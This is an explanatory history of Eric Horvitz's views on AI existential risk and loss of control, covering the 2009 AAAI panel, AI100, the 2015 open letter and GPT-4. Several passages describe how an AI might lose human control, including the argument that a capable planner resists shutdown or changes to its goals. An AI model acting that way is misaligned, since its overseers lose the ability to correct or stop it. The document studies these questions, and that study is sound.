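# Eric Horvitz on existential risk and loss of control over AI, 2009 to 2026

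## Who Horvitz is and what the 2008–2009 AI futures panel concluded

Eric Horvitz is an American computer scientist and Microsoft's Chief Scientific Officer. Since 2009 he has spoken and written about whether people could lose control of advanced AI. In 2008, as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers, he commissioned a panel of colleagues to study this and other questions. The panel doubted that people would lose control of AI on a large scale. By 2026 Horvitz was warning that people were losing their understanding of the AI systems they build.

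Horvitz studied biophysics as an undergraduate, then earned an MD and a PhD at Stanford. In graduate school he switched from studying the brain to computer science because computation looked like the most promising way to understand intelligence, he told Microsoft Research (2017) in a podcast. His dissertation dealt with decisions made under uncertainty when time is short. In one of its models, a patient is gasping for breath from one of two possible causes, and a program must decide whether to keep computing while the patient gets worse. Horvitz joined Microsoft around 1993, when it bought a start-up from his Stanford days, and he planned to stay six months at most. He was president of AAAI from 2007 to 2009. By 2017 he was managing director of Microsoft Research and oversaw its labs in six cities, according to Microsoft's biography of him. Microsoft made him its first Chief Scientific Officer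 in March 2020 (The Org, *Eric Horvitz*), and he still holds the post.

### The basic concepts

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks. People could lose control of a much less intelligent system, such as a computer worm that nobody manages to eradicate, and the result could be expensive without threatening humanity's future. The worry is that a superintelligence outside human control might do damage on an existential scale.

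The intelligence explosion is an account of how a superintelligence might arrive quickly. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked as a codebreaker at Bletchley Park, proposed it in 1965. The blog post *Imagining the Singularity in 1965…* (2009) reprints the passage, and the argument goes like this:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
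2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. Those machines could do the same again, ability would run away in an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make.

*Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* quotes Good's condition for the last step, that the machine must be "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control. If it isn't, the intelligence explosion ends in loss of control.

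The fourth step needs the most support. Better designers may produce better machines and still run into diminishing returns. A commenter on *The Singularity* (2009), a post on the computer science blog Computational Complexity, pointed out that a sequence can increase forever and still have a finite limit. Good did not say in the passage how fast the improvement would go or where it would stop. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, later popularised the idea under the name "the Singularity", and the inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil made a hopeful version famous.

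### Why Horvitz commissioned the panel

AAAI gave the panel a broad brief on the long-term effects of AI on society, which included reviewing and responding to concerns about the "loss of human control of computer-based intelligences". The brief cited Good and Vinge, along with popular films and Isaac Asimov's stories about robots that must obey behavioural laws. AAAI also asked the members to consider whether research guidelines, or policies constraining autonomous systems, would be worthwhile.

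Horvitz gave The New York Times a blunter reason for the panel in *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009). He had felt that the field would eventually have to take a public position, and he pointed to "the rising voice of the technorati" and to people who were very worried about intelligent machines. The panel was therefore in part a response to outsiders. Bart Selman, the Cornell computer scientist who chaired it with Horvitz, similarly recalled in his 2015 slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, that the warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed alarmist, but that opinion among researchers had since shifted.

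Twenty-five people took part, including the two chairs. They began by phone in mid-2008 and split into three subgroups. David McAllester of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago led the one on the pace of AI, public concerns and control. Milind Tambe led the one on potentially disruptive advances, apparently the one the chairs' report describes as working on shorter-term challenges, and David Waltz led the one on ethics and law. They then met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, on 21 and 22 February 2009. (The New York Times gave the date as 25 February, but that was a Wednesday, and other coverage describes a weekend.) AAAI's photograph of the attendees names nineteen of the twenty-five. On 15 July some members presented highlights at an AI conference in Pasadena, in a one-hour public session listed in IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009).

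In 1975, molecular biologists met at Asilomar to discuss recombinant DNA, then a new way to move genes between organisms. They had already halted certain experiments, and the meeting led to guidelines for continuing the work. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, explained that they chose the same site mostly because it is a fabulous place for a reflective meeting, but also for the symbolism. They shared the biologists' aim of social responsibility and wanted to produce a report as crisp and digestible as the one from 1975.

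They wrote that "the symbolism stops" there. The biologists had faced fast-moving developments during a moratorium, while AI had shown "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" at a pace its own researchers openly called somewhat disappointing. By 2009, however, companies were fielding AI faster, people were relying more on automation, and software toolkits were giving developers outside research access to the methods. Non-experts were also paying more attention to radical outcomes, and some panelists thought it was mostly non-experts who felt a sense of urgency.

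*Smart machines*, a New Scientist article (Campbell, 2009), contrasted AI, which was already in use, with recombinant DNA, whose practical uses still lay ahead in 1975. That makes a pause harder to arrange for AI, whatever the pace of research. Paul Berg, who had organised the 1975 meeting, told The New York Times that scientists should engage the public before the sides become entrenched, as had happened with genetically modified food.

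### The interim report

Horvitz and Selman published their account in August 2009 and labelled it an interim report. There seems to have been no final report. AAAI's page on the panel lists only the chairs' report and the slides from Pasadena.

McAllester's subgroup covered the question of control. Its members began with popular hopes and fears, noting that the public, science-fiction writers and futurists tend to dwell on radical outcomes, utopian or catastrophic, and to overlook the wide range of ordinary opportunities and problems that come with using AI. They reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion and research on rules for the behaviour of autonomous systems, some of which resembles a formal version of Asimov's laws. Their conclusion was "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion", about a "coming singularity", and about "the large-scale loss of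 control of intelligent systems".

Horvitz and Selman, the panel's chairs, wrote that participants felt more research would be valuable on understanding and verifying the range of behaviours of complex computational systems, to minimise unexpected outcomes. Verifying a system here means establishing beforehand what it can and cannot do. Some panelists also wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and to distinguish classes of accelerating intelligence. The chairs wrote that such technical work would probably improve understanding of how likely each variant was and what risks it carried.

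The group also suggested that scientists tell people and organisations about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes", explain why they themselves were comfortable, and redirect attention to actionable, shorter-term challenges.

The last two recommendations are hard to reconcile. If researchers still had to define an intelligence explosion before they could say much about its likelihood, they were poorly placed to assure the public that it was unlikely. A charitable reading is that the reassurance concerned the novelists' versions, while the proposed research concerned a more exact concept that nobody had yet written down. Horvitz and Selman did write of scepticism towards "the radical views expressed by futurists and science-fiction authors", but their sentence about the intelligence explosion is not limited to those views.

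More seriously, they published no argument. They recommended sharing the rationale for scientists' comfort but did not give it. They estimated no probabilities and disputed no step of Good's reasoning. The closest thing to a reason in the document is the remark about disappointing progress, which appears in the comparison with 1975.

According to Campbell's article, most members thought an intelligence explosion unlikely in the foreseeable future because no project then under way could lead to systems capable of improving themselves. That was a good reason not to expect one in 2010, but it has no bearing on what would happen once somebody started such a project. Campbell also reported that the members agreed unanimously that human-level AI was possible in principle. Their estimates of when it might come ranged from 20 to 1,000 years, and anyone who takes the shorter estimates seriously would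 want a fuller argument for reassurance.

### The shorter-term concerns

The chairs were more concrete about near-term risks, meaning harms from AI systems already in use or close to it. Their main example was malicious software that learns about its victims. Future viruses and worms might gather information about a person or organisation from many channels, reason about that target over a long period, and then do damage, possibly in secret. Horvitz and Selman knew of no such attack. They reported a shared sense that investing in defences, including cryptography and intrusion detection, would be wise before any evidence of criminal efforts appeared.

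Campbell gave the example of a smartphone virus that silently monitors the owner's messages, voice, diary and bank details, then impersonates the owner with little guidance from the thieves. Most of the researchers thought they could build one. "If we could do it, they could," said Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University, referring to organised crime. The panel recommended work on this threat before anyone had observed it. Its only similar step on self-improving systems, which also did not exist yet, was to ask for better definitions.

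The subgroup on shorter-term challenges wanted research on using AI to protect privacy, on smooth handovers between automated reasoning and human control, and on machines that can explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties. The group on ethics and law asked who would be liable when an autonomous system causes harm that nobody foresaw. It gave medical treatment and weapons targeting as examples of high-stakes decisions. It also considered machines that appear to care about people but have no such feelings. The New York Times also reported concern about job losses, and agreement among the researchers that robots able to kill autonomously already existed or soon would.

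### Whose view it was

"Overall skepticism" is the two chairs' description of the group's mood. They printed no vote or dissents, and McAllester's views suggest that the skepticism was not unanimous. He led the subgroup under whose heading it appears, yet in July 2009 he told the Computational Complexity blogger that the singularity could come within a couple of decades and would definitely happen eventually. The first milestone he expected was computers that people can easily converse with, and the second was a "chain reaction" in which a computer repeatedly improves itself. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* quotes a newspaper report in which he called the singularity an "incredibly dangerous scenario".

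Mitchell's views also shifted a little. He told The New York Times that he had gone in very optimistic and had thought the predictions of Kurzweil and Bill Joy, the Sun Microsystems co-founder who feared such machines, were far off. The meeting made him want to speak out more, especially about the vast amounts of personal data that companies and others collect.

Wallach and Allen (2009), in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, also criticized the panel's membership, observing that nobody from the machine ethics community, the researchers who study how to build moral decision-making into machines, had been at the event. The chairs' recommendation to engage ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars somewhat supports their criticism.

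### Objections and the 2012 commentaries

Hibbard (2010), in *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices*, attacked the panel's advice on outreach because he objected to telling the public to relax. He argued that the mind has a physical basis, that technology can eventually do whatever is physically possible, and that machines much more intelligent than humans would therefore probably exist within the lifetimes of children already born. He did not dispute the panel's view that people might well keep control of such machines, but he asked which people would have that control. He feared mass unemployment, robot armies serving dictators, and a society in which the rich buy bigger minds and use them to get richer.

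In 2012 Springer reprinted Horvitz and Selman's *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* in a book on the singularity, with two commentaries. Itamar Arel, who wrote the critical one, read the report as reflecting the disappointment of researchers who had waited decades for a breakthrough and had settled into a narrow idea of what AI is. He argued that a breakthrough might still come in the not so distant future, and saw a promising niche in deep machine learning, a method loosely inspired by the layered structure of the brain's cortex. He wanted researchers to assume that human-level AI was plausible and ask how long people would be able to control its direction. He warned that simply dismissing such scenarios might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions".

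Arel was a bit unfair to the panel, which had accepted that human-level AI was possible but doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion or a loss of control. Still, his diagnosis has some merit. The closest the report came to giving a reason for calm was that past progress had been slow, which is a weak guide to a field that may be one good idea away from moving quickly.

Vinge wrote the other commentary, which was surprisingly friendly. He agreed that AI research is just one part of a very large human undertaking, and he called better collaboration between people and machines, together with continued discussion, the most important measure for a good outcome. He did not contest the panel's scepticism about his idea of the Singularity. He wrote that talk about it is only partly about avoiding disaster.

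### What Horvitz said in his own name

The report is joint work on behalf of a group, so we can't tell from it what Horvitz himself believed in 2009. His interviews are better evidence. He told The New York Times that computer scientists must respond to the notions of superintelligent machines and of AI systems run amok, which is not the same as endorsing them. "Technologists are replacing religion," he said, and he compared their ideas to the Rapture, when, in some Christian beliefs, God takes the faithful up to heaven. He also said the panel was looking for ways to guide research towards improving society and away from a technological catastrophe. The newspaper mentioned high-security laboratories as one possibility. He was hopeful overall and gave no numerical estimate of the likelihood of a catastrophe.

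Horvitz also told Campbell that summer that, besides the threat from malware, people were close to creating systems so complex and opaque that they would not understand them (Campbell's paraphrase). That remark looks more important now than it probably did then. Opacity means that people can see an AI system's results but cannot follow how it works. The interim report raises the problem only as a reason to make machine learning more transparent, among the shorter-term topics.

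In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) recalled the panel members' overall optimism about the value of AI but did not repeat their scepticism about loss of control. He wrote that many of the matters they had discussed "would not be easy to address in a single setting", so he proposed AI100, a study at Stanford meant to run for a century.

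## The Hundred Year Study, the Puerto Rico conference and the 2015 dispute over superintelligence

Stanford agreed in June 2014 to host AI100, the century-long study that Horvitz had proposed a few months earlier. Under the plan in his memo, a standing committee with rotating members recruits a panel every five years, and the panel spends a year assessing how AI is affecting people and society. Stanford keeps a public archive. Horvitz also listed eighteen topics in the memo. Loss of control is the fourteenth, after the safety of autonomous systems and before the psychology of living with smart machines, though he called the list a sampling and did not rank it.

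Horvitz attributed the idea of losing control of AI to others ("Some have speculated") and did not say how likely it was. He distinguished a slow, insidious route from a fast one that ends in a singularity. He asked whether such outcomes were possible, how they might arise, and what people could do in advance to make them less likely. "Anxieties need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted," he wrote. Research could either show that the feared outcomes were infeasible or suggest ways to reduce the risk.

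That is more open than the 2009 panel's advice to tell the public that radical outcomes were unlikely. But the memo still leans towards optimism. Horvitz thought the harm from delays in using AI, including lives lost for lack of better healthcare, would probably continue to outweigh the concerns that some people had voiced. He also wanted AI100 to study where fears of superintelligence come from, and whether premature anxiety might slow or even shut down useful research. His most technical question, in the entry on safety, was whether a system could recognise that it did not know enough to act and ask people for help. He noted that progress on this would be relevant to loss of control.

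AI100's first study panel wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* that a race of superhuman robots was not on the horizon and was probably not even possible. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) quotes a complaint about this from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, who was surprised that AI researchers themselves were calling superintelligence impossible. Horvitz did not write the panel's statement, and he had left the question open in his memo.

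### The Puerto Rico conference and the open letter

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in 2014 to reduce extreme risks from powerful technologies, held a conference on the future of AI in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. It invited AI researchers from universities and companies to meet economists, lawyers and ethicists, and kept the press out. FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists Horvitz among the eleven members of the scientific organising committee, along with Selman, Russell and the three founders of the AI company DeepMind.

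Horvitz probably did not attend the Puerto Rico conference. His name is not in the published programme, the caption to the group photograph, or the list of participants in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015). The list is incomplete, since it omits a few people who are in the photograph, such as the writer Sam Harris. Peter Norvig of Google, another committee member, is also missing from all three records.

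FLI released an open letter on 11 January, according to World Book's *Scientists and Tech Leaders Warn of Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2015). AI Magazine later printed the letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), and listed its earliest signatories in the order they signed. Horvitz is third, after Russell and Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University who was then president of AAAI. Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time the magazine went to press.

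Signing the letter committed Horvitz to rather little on existential risk. The signatories called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The terms "superintelligence", "extinction" and "loss of control" do not appear in it. This helps explain how Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory, could sign the same letter as Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the case for worry.

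Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) did discuss superintelligence in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, the longer document that accompanied the letter. They thanked Horvitz for feedback and cited his 1987 work on reasoning with limited computing resources. They also quoted the AI100 memo in their section on long-term control, though in slightly different words from the version on Microsoft's website, perhaps because they had an earlier draft. Horvitz asked in the posted memo what research would help to address "concerns about the rise of a dangerous superintelligence", but in their quotation he asked about research on "the possibility of the rise" of one. They also started the quotation just after "Some have speculated that" and left out the remark about unwarranted anxieties, so Horvitz comes across as more worried than in the memo.

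Russell and colleagues gave a better reason than public anxiety for studying the problem. They argued that a modest investment in safety research makes sense if there is a non-negligible chance of AI that outperforms people at most mental tasks, just as people insure their homes without expecting a fire. They thought few researchers would confidently call that chance negligible, given how badly experts had done at such predictions. In 1933, for example, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard came up with the nuclear chain reaction.

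They also offered an answer to Horvitz's question about how loss of control might arise:

1. Suppose an AI system selects whatever actions best allow it to complete its task.
2. If people switch the system off or give it a different task, it will not complete the original one.
3. So avoiding shutdown and avoiding changes to its goals are natural subgoals for it, whatever the task is.

The argument requires only a system that plans well enough to see the second step and is capable enough to act on it. It does not require malice or an intelligence explosion. Researchers call a system that lacks this tendency corrigible, and the three authors thought work on building one looked tractable.

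Selman spoke at the conference in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", alongside Bostrom, Elon Musk and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The 2009 panel that he and Horvitz chaired had seen no great urgency. Selman told the audience that, five years later, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically. His main explanation was that machines were finally beginning to see and hear. For fifty years researchers had developed methods for planning and reasoning, assuming that something else would supply perceptual input, and that input was now available.

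Much of the improvement came from deep learning, the field that Arel had singled out in his 2012 criticism of the panel. Its core ideas dated from the mid-1980s but needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. Selman admitted that many researchers had given up on them and had not expected the advance. This counts fairly directly against the 2009 panel's use of slow past progress as a guide.

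Selman found no consensus on what to do about it. The biologists of 1975 could physically contain their experiments and ban a few of them, whereas the techniques behind a lethal drone, such as face recognition, already had many ordinary uses. He thought safeguards inside AI systems, such as provable limits on a system's behaviour or a separate AI module that monitors it, were more promising than restrictions.

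### Horvitz's public statements from January to April 2015

Later in January, Horvitz received AAAI's Feigenbaum Prize for his research and recorded a video interview about the future of AI. The BBC's *Out of control AI will not kill us, believes Microsoft Research chief* quoted his comment on the long-term prospect of losing control of certain kinds of intelligences: "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen." It contrasted this with the views of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had warned in December that AI could "spell the end of the human race", and Musk, who had compared developing AI to summoning a demon.

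Horvitz's reason was that "we will be very proactive in terms of how we field AI systems". This prediction about people implies that control depends on developers taking care. Many of those who were worried believed something similar, but were less sure that developers would take that care. In the same interview, Horvitz predicted that AI would be the next, and possibly the last, enduring battlefield among the big technology companies, and that competition between digital assistants would increase investment. He did not discuss the tension between the care he expected and such competition, which gives companies a reason to release products before they have taken enough care.

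Horvitz was more guarded in writing. In an essay to mark the prize, he called himself optimistic but said people would need to stay vigilant about "potential risks and rough edges". His examples were AI that drives cars or controls surgical robots, and the risk to privacy from software that can infer a great deal about people from scraps of data they have shared. On the anxieties that well-known people had expressed about machine intelligence, he referred readers to an article he had just written with Dietterich.

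*Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015), introduced on the Computing Community Consortium's blog on 26 January, discussed software errors, cyberattacks and what it called the Sorcerer's Apprentice problem, in which a machine carries out an order too literally. Wladawsky-Berger (2017), who admired the article, quoted its warning that "we must redouble our efforts in software quality" as AI is used in cars, surgery and weapons. Dietterich and Horvitz treated the feared loss of control over superintelligence as another case of people giving a machine the wrong instructions, which they said was "not a new problem". They wrote that AI doomsday scenarios belonged more to science fiction than to science fact.

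Readers argued about this online. One critic wrote that the authors' remedy relied on systems that could judge which requests were reasonable and notice failures in their own understanding, and that AI was notoriously bad at both. More importantly, the critic wrote, they had not addressed the idea that superintelligence makes control a different and harder problem, probably because they did not believe superintelligence would ever exist.

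Others defended Dietterich and Horvitz. The critic had cut off the quotation just before they wrote that much work remained, and both had been among the first to sign the FLI letter. In response to the complaint that nobody in mainstream academic AI was working on how to control a superintelligence, one defender said that such work was quickly becoming mainstream and that treating it that way would achieve more than treating it as fringe.

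The defenders were right that the quotation understated the article's concern about risk. But the omitted sentences were about programming errors, cyberattacks and misunderstood instructions. The letter does not mention superintelligence either, so the critic's main objection still holds.

Dietterich made a similar argument in March. In comments published by Oregon State University, he said the most realistic dangers were basic mistakes, breakdowns and cyberattacks, rather than powerful machines running amok. He also welcomed the $10 million that Musk had given FLI for safety research.

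By then some reports had cast Horvitz as the opponent of Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, who had said that he shared Musk's safety concerns. In *Gates & Musk discuss AI*, Max Tegmark (2015), the MIT physicist who had co-founded FLI, quoted Gates asking of people who dismissed those concerns, "How can they not see what a huge challenge this is?" On 10 April Horvitz joined Russell and Tegmark on the radio programme Science Friday for *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015), where he denied that there was a rift with Gates. According to the transcript in Galef (2015), *Russell, Horvitz, and Tegmark on Science Friday*, he said that he and Gates had recently discussed the subject at length, that the press had over-interpreted a few words, and that both felt the issues needed attention. "We shouldn't just march ahead in a carefree manner," he said, adding that he was still largely optimistic.

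Galef was writing for FLI, which wanted to show that the experts agreed. They did agree that the subject deserved attention. But Horvitz did not withdraw his January prediction that people would keep control, and the quoted answer does not show how likely he or Gates thought a catastrophe was.

### The October Viewpoint

In October, Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) published *Rise of Concerns about AI*, a longer, revised version of their argument, in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the main professional society for computing. They replaced the sentence about science fiction with a statement that computer scientists must keep studying every way people might lose control of AI, even if the risks seemed "very small and far in the future". They called for deeper study of whether superintelligence could lead to even temporary losses of control, and for new safety practices if that research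 found a significant risk. They also toned down their example of an over-literal self-driving car, which drove at 300 mph and ran over pedestrians in the January version but drove at 125 mph and put pedestrians at risk in the October one.

In the revision, Horvitz put his name to the claim that loss of control deserved research in its own right, and not only because people were anxious about it. The two men still seem to have thought the risk very small, and they wrote that the near-term risks were more important. Neither article explains the revision. The Puerto Rico conference and the open letter can't account for it on their own, because both came before the January article. Part of the reason may be the audience, since a sentence that reassures the public can look careless to colleagues who have started to take the subject seriously.

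Dietterich and Horvitz wanted researchers to concentrate on five near-term risks:

- Bugs. Engineers test autopilot and spacecraft software very carefully, and AI needs the same treatment. It is harder to guarantee the behaviour of a system that has learned from data, or that meets a situation nobody foresaw. One remedy is a second process that watches the system and intervenes when it departs from the designer's intentions.
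- Cyberattacks. Besides breaking in, an attacker could tamper with the data a system learns from or with the preferences that guide its decisions.
- The Sorcerer's Apprentice. An AI told to get to the airport as quickly as possible has to work out what the passenger means, and has to know when to stop and "ask for directions".
- Shared autonomy. A pilot who takes over suddenly from an autopilot may not know what the aircraft is doing, and such confusion has contributed to accidents.
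- Socioeconomic impacts. Automation was probably at least partly responsible for the growing gap between output per person and median wages, and the authors wanted policies to share the gains broadly.

They also described how a disaster could happen without superintelligence. Somebody might give an autonomous system control of weapons, a large part of the financial markets or machines that synthesise biologically active molecules, without careful oversight or a failsafe. Such a system "would not need to be particularly intelligent to pose risks".

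Selman's slides described dramatic acceleration, but in the Viewpoint Dietterich and Horvitz described the same few years as a period of slow, steady progress on separate "wedges" of intelligence, such as vision and language, with surprisingly little progress on general intelligence. Slow progress had also been the closest thing to an argument in the 2009 report. Dietterich and Horvitz now added a second argument.

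### Does computational complexity rule out an intelligence explosion?

Dietterich and Horvitz acknowledged that nobody had formally explored the intelligence explosion in depth, but wrote that the idea "runs counter to our current understandings" of the limits that computational complexity places on learning and reasoning. They did not spell out the argument, so what follows is a reconstruction.

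Complexity theory is the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. For example, a salesman looking for the shortest round trip through 10 cities has 181,440 possible routes, and with 20 cities he has about 60 million billion. Some methods are faster than checking every route, but all the exact methods known in 2015 became impractical in the worst case as the number of cities grew. If designing a more intelligent machine is like this, each improvement takes more work than the last, and a machine that puts the same effort into every round of self-improvement gains less each time.

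The table below is illustrative. It shows the total gain in ability, in arbitrary units, after several rounds under different assumptions about how the gains change.

| Rounds | Equal gains (1, 1, 1, …) | Halving gains (1, 0.5, 0.25, …) | Slowly shrinking gains (1, 1/2, 1/3, …) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.75 | 1.83 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.998 | 2.93 |
| 100 | 100 | just under 2 | 5.19 |

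If the gains halve each time, the total levels off at 2 however long the process runs. If the gains are equal, the total grows steadily without limit, but it doesn't explode unless the rounds also get shorter. In the last column, each gain is smaller than the one before, yet the total still eventually passes any number, though very slowly. The complexity argument therefore works only if improvement gets harder fast enough for the total to level off.

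Even when there is a ceiling, the arithmetic doesn't imply that it is near human ability. If the first gain is 1 and each later gain is half the previous one, the total approaches 2. If each is 90% of the previous one, the total approaches 10, and at 99% it approaches 100. Complexity theory doesn't determine that percentage, and human ability has no special status in it.

The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* develops this objection at length, mainly against the writer Ramez Naam, who supposed that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. On that assumption, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could produce a successor only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team, which is roughly 70% of the AI's own level. The essay argues that the AI could copy itself and get 100%. It could also acquire more computers, whereas Naam held the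 amount of computation fixed.

The worst case is also often irrelevant. By 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.05% of the shortest possible length, because a good approximation takes much less computation than an exact answer. Go is also very hard in the complexity theorist's sense, yet computers came to play it far better than people. The essay quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who observed that robots wouldn't need to solve every hard problem efficiently to defeat humanity. They would "merely need to be smarter than us", with rules of thumb that are imperfect but better than ours.

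These objections defeat the complexity argument as a reason to think AI will stay near human level. They do not show that an intelligence explosion will happen, and the history of research offers a better sceptical case. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024), a philosophy paper, opens with Horvitz and Selman's 2009 panel. Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence and disputes only how fast it would grow after that. His main evidence is that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Semiconductor research productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014.

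However, computer chips kept improving at a roughly constant rate throughout that period because companies added enough money and people to make up for the decline. The dispute is over whether AI could do the same for AI research by supplying the extra researchers itself. Thorstad is also arguing against a strong claim, that machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and people could lose control of a far less intelligent system.

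Dietterich and Horvitz partly conceded this. Just after the remark about complexity, they wrote that self-design and optimisation "might still lead to significant jumps in competencies". They did not say how large a jump would be dangerous, or whether one might take a system past human ability. They also did not discuss the argument that a capable planner has reason to avoid being switched off, which Horvitz would have seen in the research priorities document if he read its section on control. Their remedy for the Sorcerer's Apprentice problem was a machine that understands what people intend and asks when it is unsure. But a system could understand that its owners want to shut it down and still resist, if its goals give it reason to.

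## Governance work from 2016 and the debates over risk in 2023

In January 2015 Horvitz predicted that people would keep control of AI because developers would release it carefully. From 2016 he helped run four organisations that could promote such care, two in the technology industry and two that advised the US government. They worked mainly on near-term risks.

### The Partnership, Aether and two government bodies

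Large technology companies announced the Partnership on AI in 2016. In the first half of 2017, people from industry, academia and civil society set it up as a nonprofit that recommends best practices for developing and using AI but cannot make companies adopt them. Horvitz describes himself on his website as its founding chair.

Horvitz chaired Microsoft's Aether Committee, which advises the company on the responsible use of AI. In *Reflections on AI and the future of human flourishing*, Horvitz (2023) recalled that the committee established Microsoft's AI principles with the company's leadership in 2017. In the autumn of 2022, OpenAI gave Aether early access to its new language model, GPT-4, so that the committee could look for problems before release. Committee members focused on safety, accuracy, privacy and fairness.

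A few months later Microsoft put a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine. Mathews (2023) asked Horvitz about the preparations in an interview for Fortune, *Microsoft's chief scientific officer, one of the world's leading A.I. experts*. He estimated that more than 120 people had worked on the safety and trustworthiness of this and related products, with daily check-ins. Microsoft had just laid off a team called "ethics and society", which he described as small and peripheral to that work. He also said that some early users had found ways to make the chatbot behave erratically, for example by talking to it for hours in one conversation, which Microsoft's testers may not have tried. He considered a limited public preview one of the best tests a company can run.

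That is a reasonable way to find faults in a chatbot, which Microsoft can change or withdraw, but a poor way to guard against loss of control, which would leave people unable to change or withdraw the system.

Horvitz was also a commissioner on the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created in 2018 and which finished its work in 2021. Its final report recommended that the United States publicly affirm that only human beings can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. This recommendation concerns control over a decision that people might hand to a machine, rather than the loss of control over a machine itself.

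Commissioners and members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, wrote *Caution ahead*, published in The Hill on 17 May 2021. Horvitz lists it among his own work. They worried about how the government itself might use AI. An agency could buy location records from millions of mobile phones, or huge collections of face images taken from the web, and analyse them without a warrant. They asked for a temporary task force to say when agencies must assess such risks, what rules biometric technology should meet, and who should oversee federal AI independently. They did not discuss superintelligence or loss of control.

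From 2021 to 2025 Horvitz sat on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a group of outside experts. He co-led its studies in healthcare and the biosciences, according to the National Academy of Medicine's *Eric Horvitz, MD, PhD*. He also lists the council's study of cyber-physical resilience, on keeping services such as power and water running when their computer systems fail. Such resilience would limit the damage from some AI accidents and attacks.

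### The Science editorial

Horvitz set out his priorities in "AI, People, and Society", a July 2017 editorial in the journal Science. He gave the fear of superintelligence and loss of control one sentence, remarking that it echoed "themes from age-old stories". He then discussed more immediate problems at greater length. Software trained on biased data might mislead doctors and judges. Governments might use AI for surveillance, criminals might exploit it, and others might use it to manipulate people with precision. It might also destabilise military affairs, displace workers and widen wealth inequality.

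Horvitz did not dismiss the longer-term worry. He wanted conversations to bridge the disagreement about superintelligence and "malevolent AI", and he thought specifying the trajectories and outcomes that people feared was a promising approach. He also wanted to involve engineers who knew about software verification, security and failsafe design. The 2009 panel had asked for much the same, so eight years later the basic work of specifying what might go wrong apparently still had not been done. The word "malevolent" did not help with that work, because Russell and colleagues' argument about shutdown does not assume that the AI is malicious.

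Horvitz ended the editorial with Isaac Asimov's view that the answer to dangerous knowledge is wisdom, not ignorance, and that people should learn to handle danger safely. Six years later, he took a similar position on whether to pause AI.

### What Horvitz and his colleagues claimed about GPT-4

In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck, Horvitz and other Microsoft researchers released *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, an account of their experiments with an early version of GPT-4. They argued that one could reasonably view GPT-4 as an early, incomplete form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people across a very wide range of tasks.

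Their evidence was the range of tasks the model could do in response to short, simple questions. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in a text. Horvitz told Mathews that nobody on the team had expected a system without visual training to know how to draw or recognise images, but it could do both. He also mentioned unexpected abilities in medicine, chemistry, physics and mathematics.

Just as oddly, the model could prove in Shakespearean verse that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and then get a multiplication wrong. It was also bad at backtracking, or returning to an earlier step when a line of reasoning fails. Horvitz called it "fabulously brilliant and embarrassingly stupid" and concluded that it was not really human-like. He was uncertain whether language models would lead to general intelligence, and compared what the team had seen to sparks from a flint, which may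 or may not start anything that lasts.

Even with those hedges, the paper undercut the argument that AI progress was slow, which Horvitz had made with Selman in 2009 and with Dietterich in 2015. In 2023 Microsoft wrote on its blog that developments it had expected around 2033 would arrive in 2023 instead. Horvitz told Mathews, "And it's going faster than we thought."

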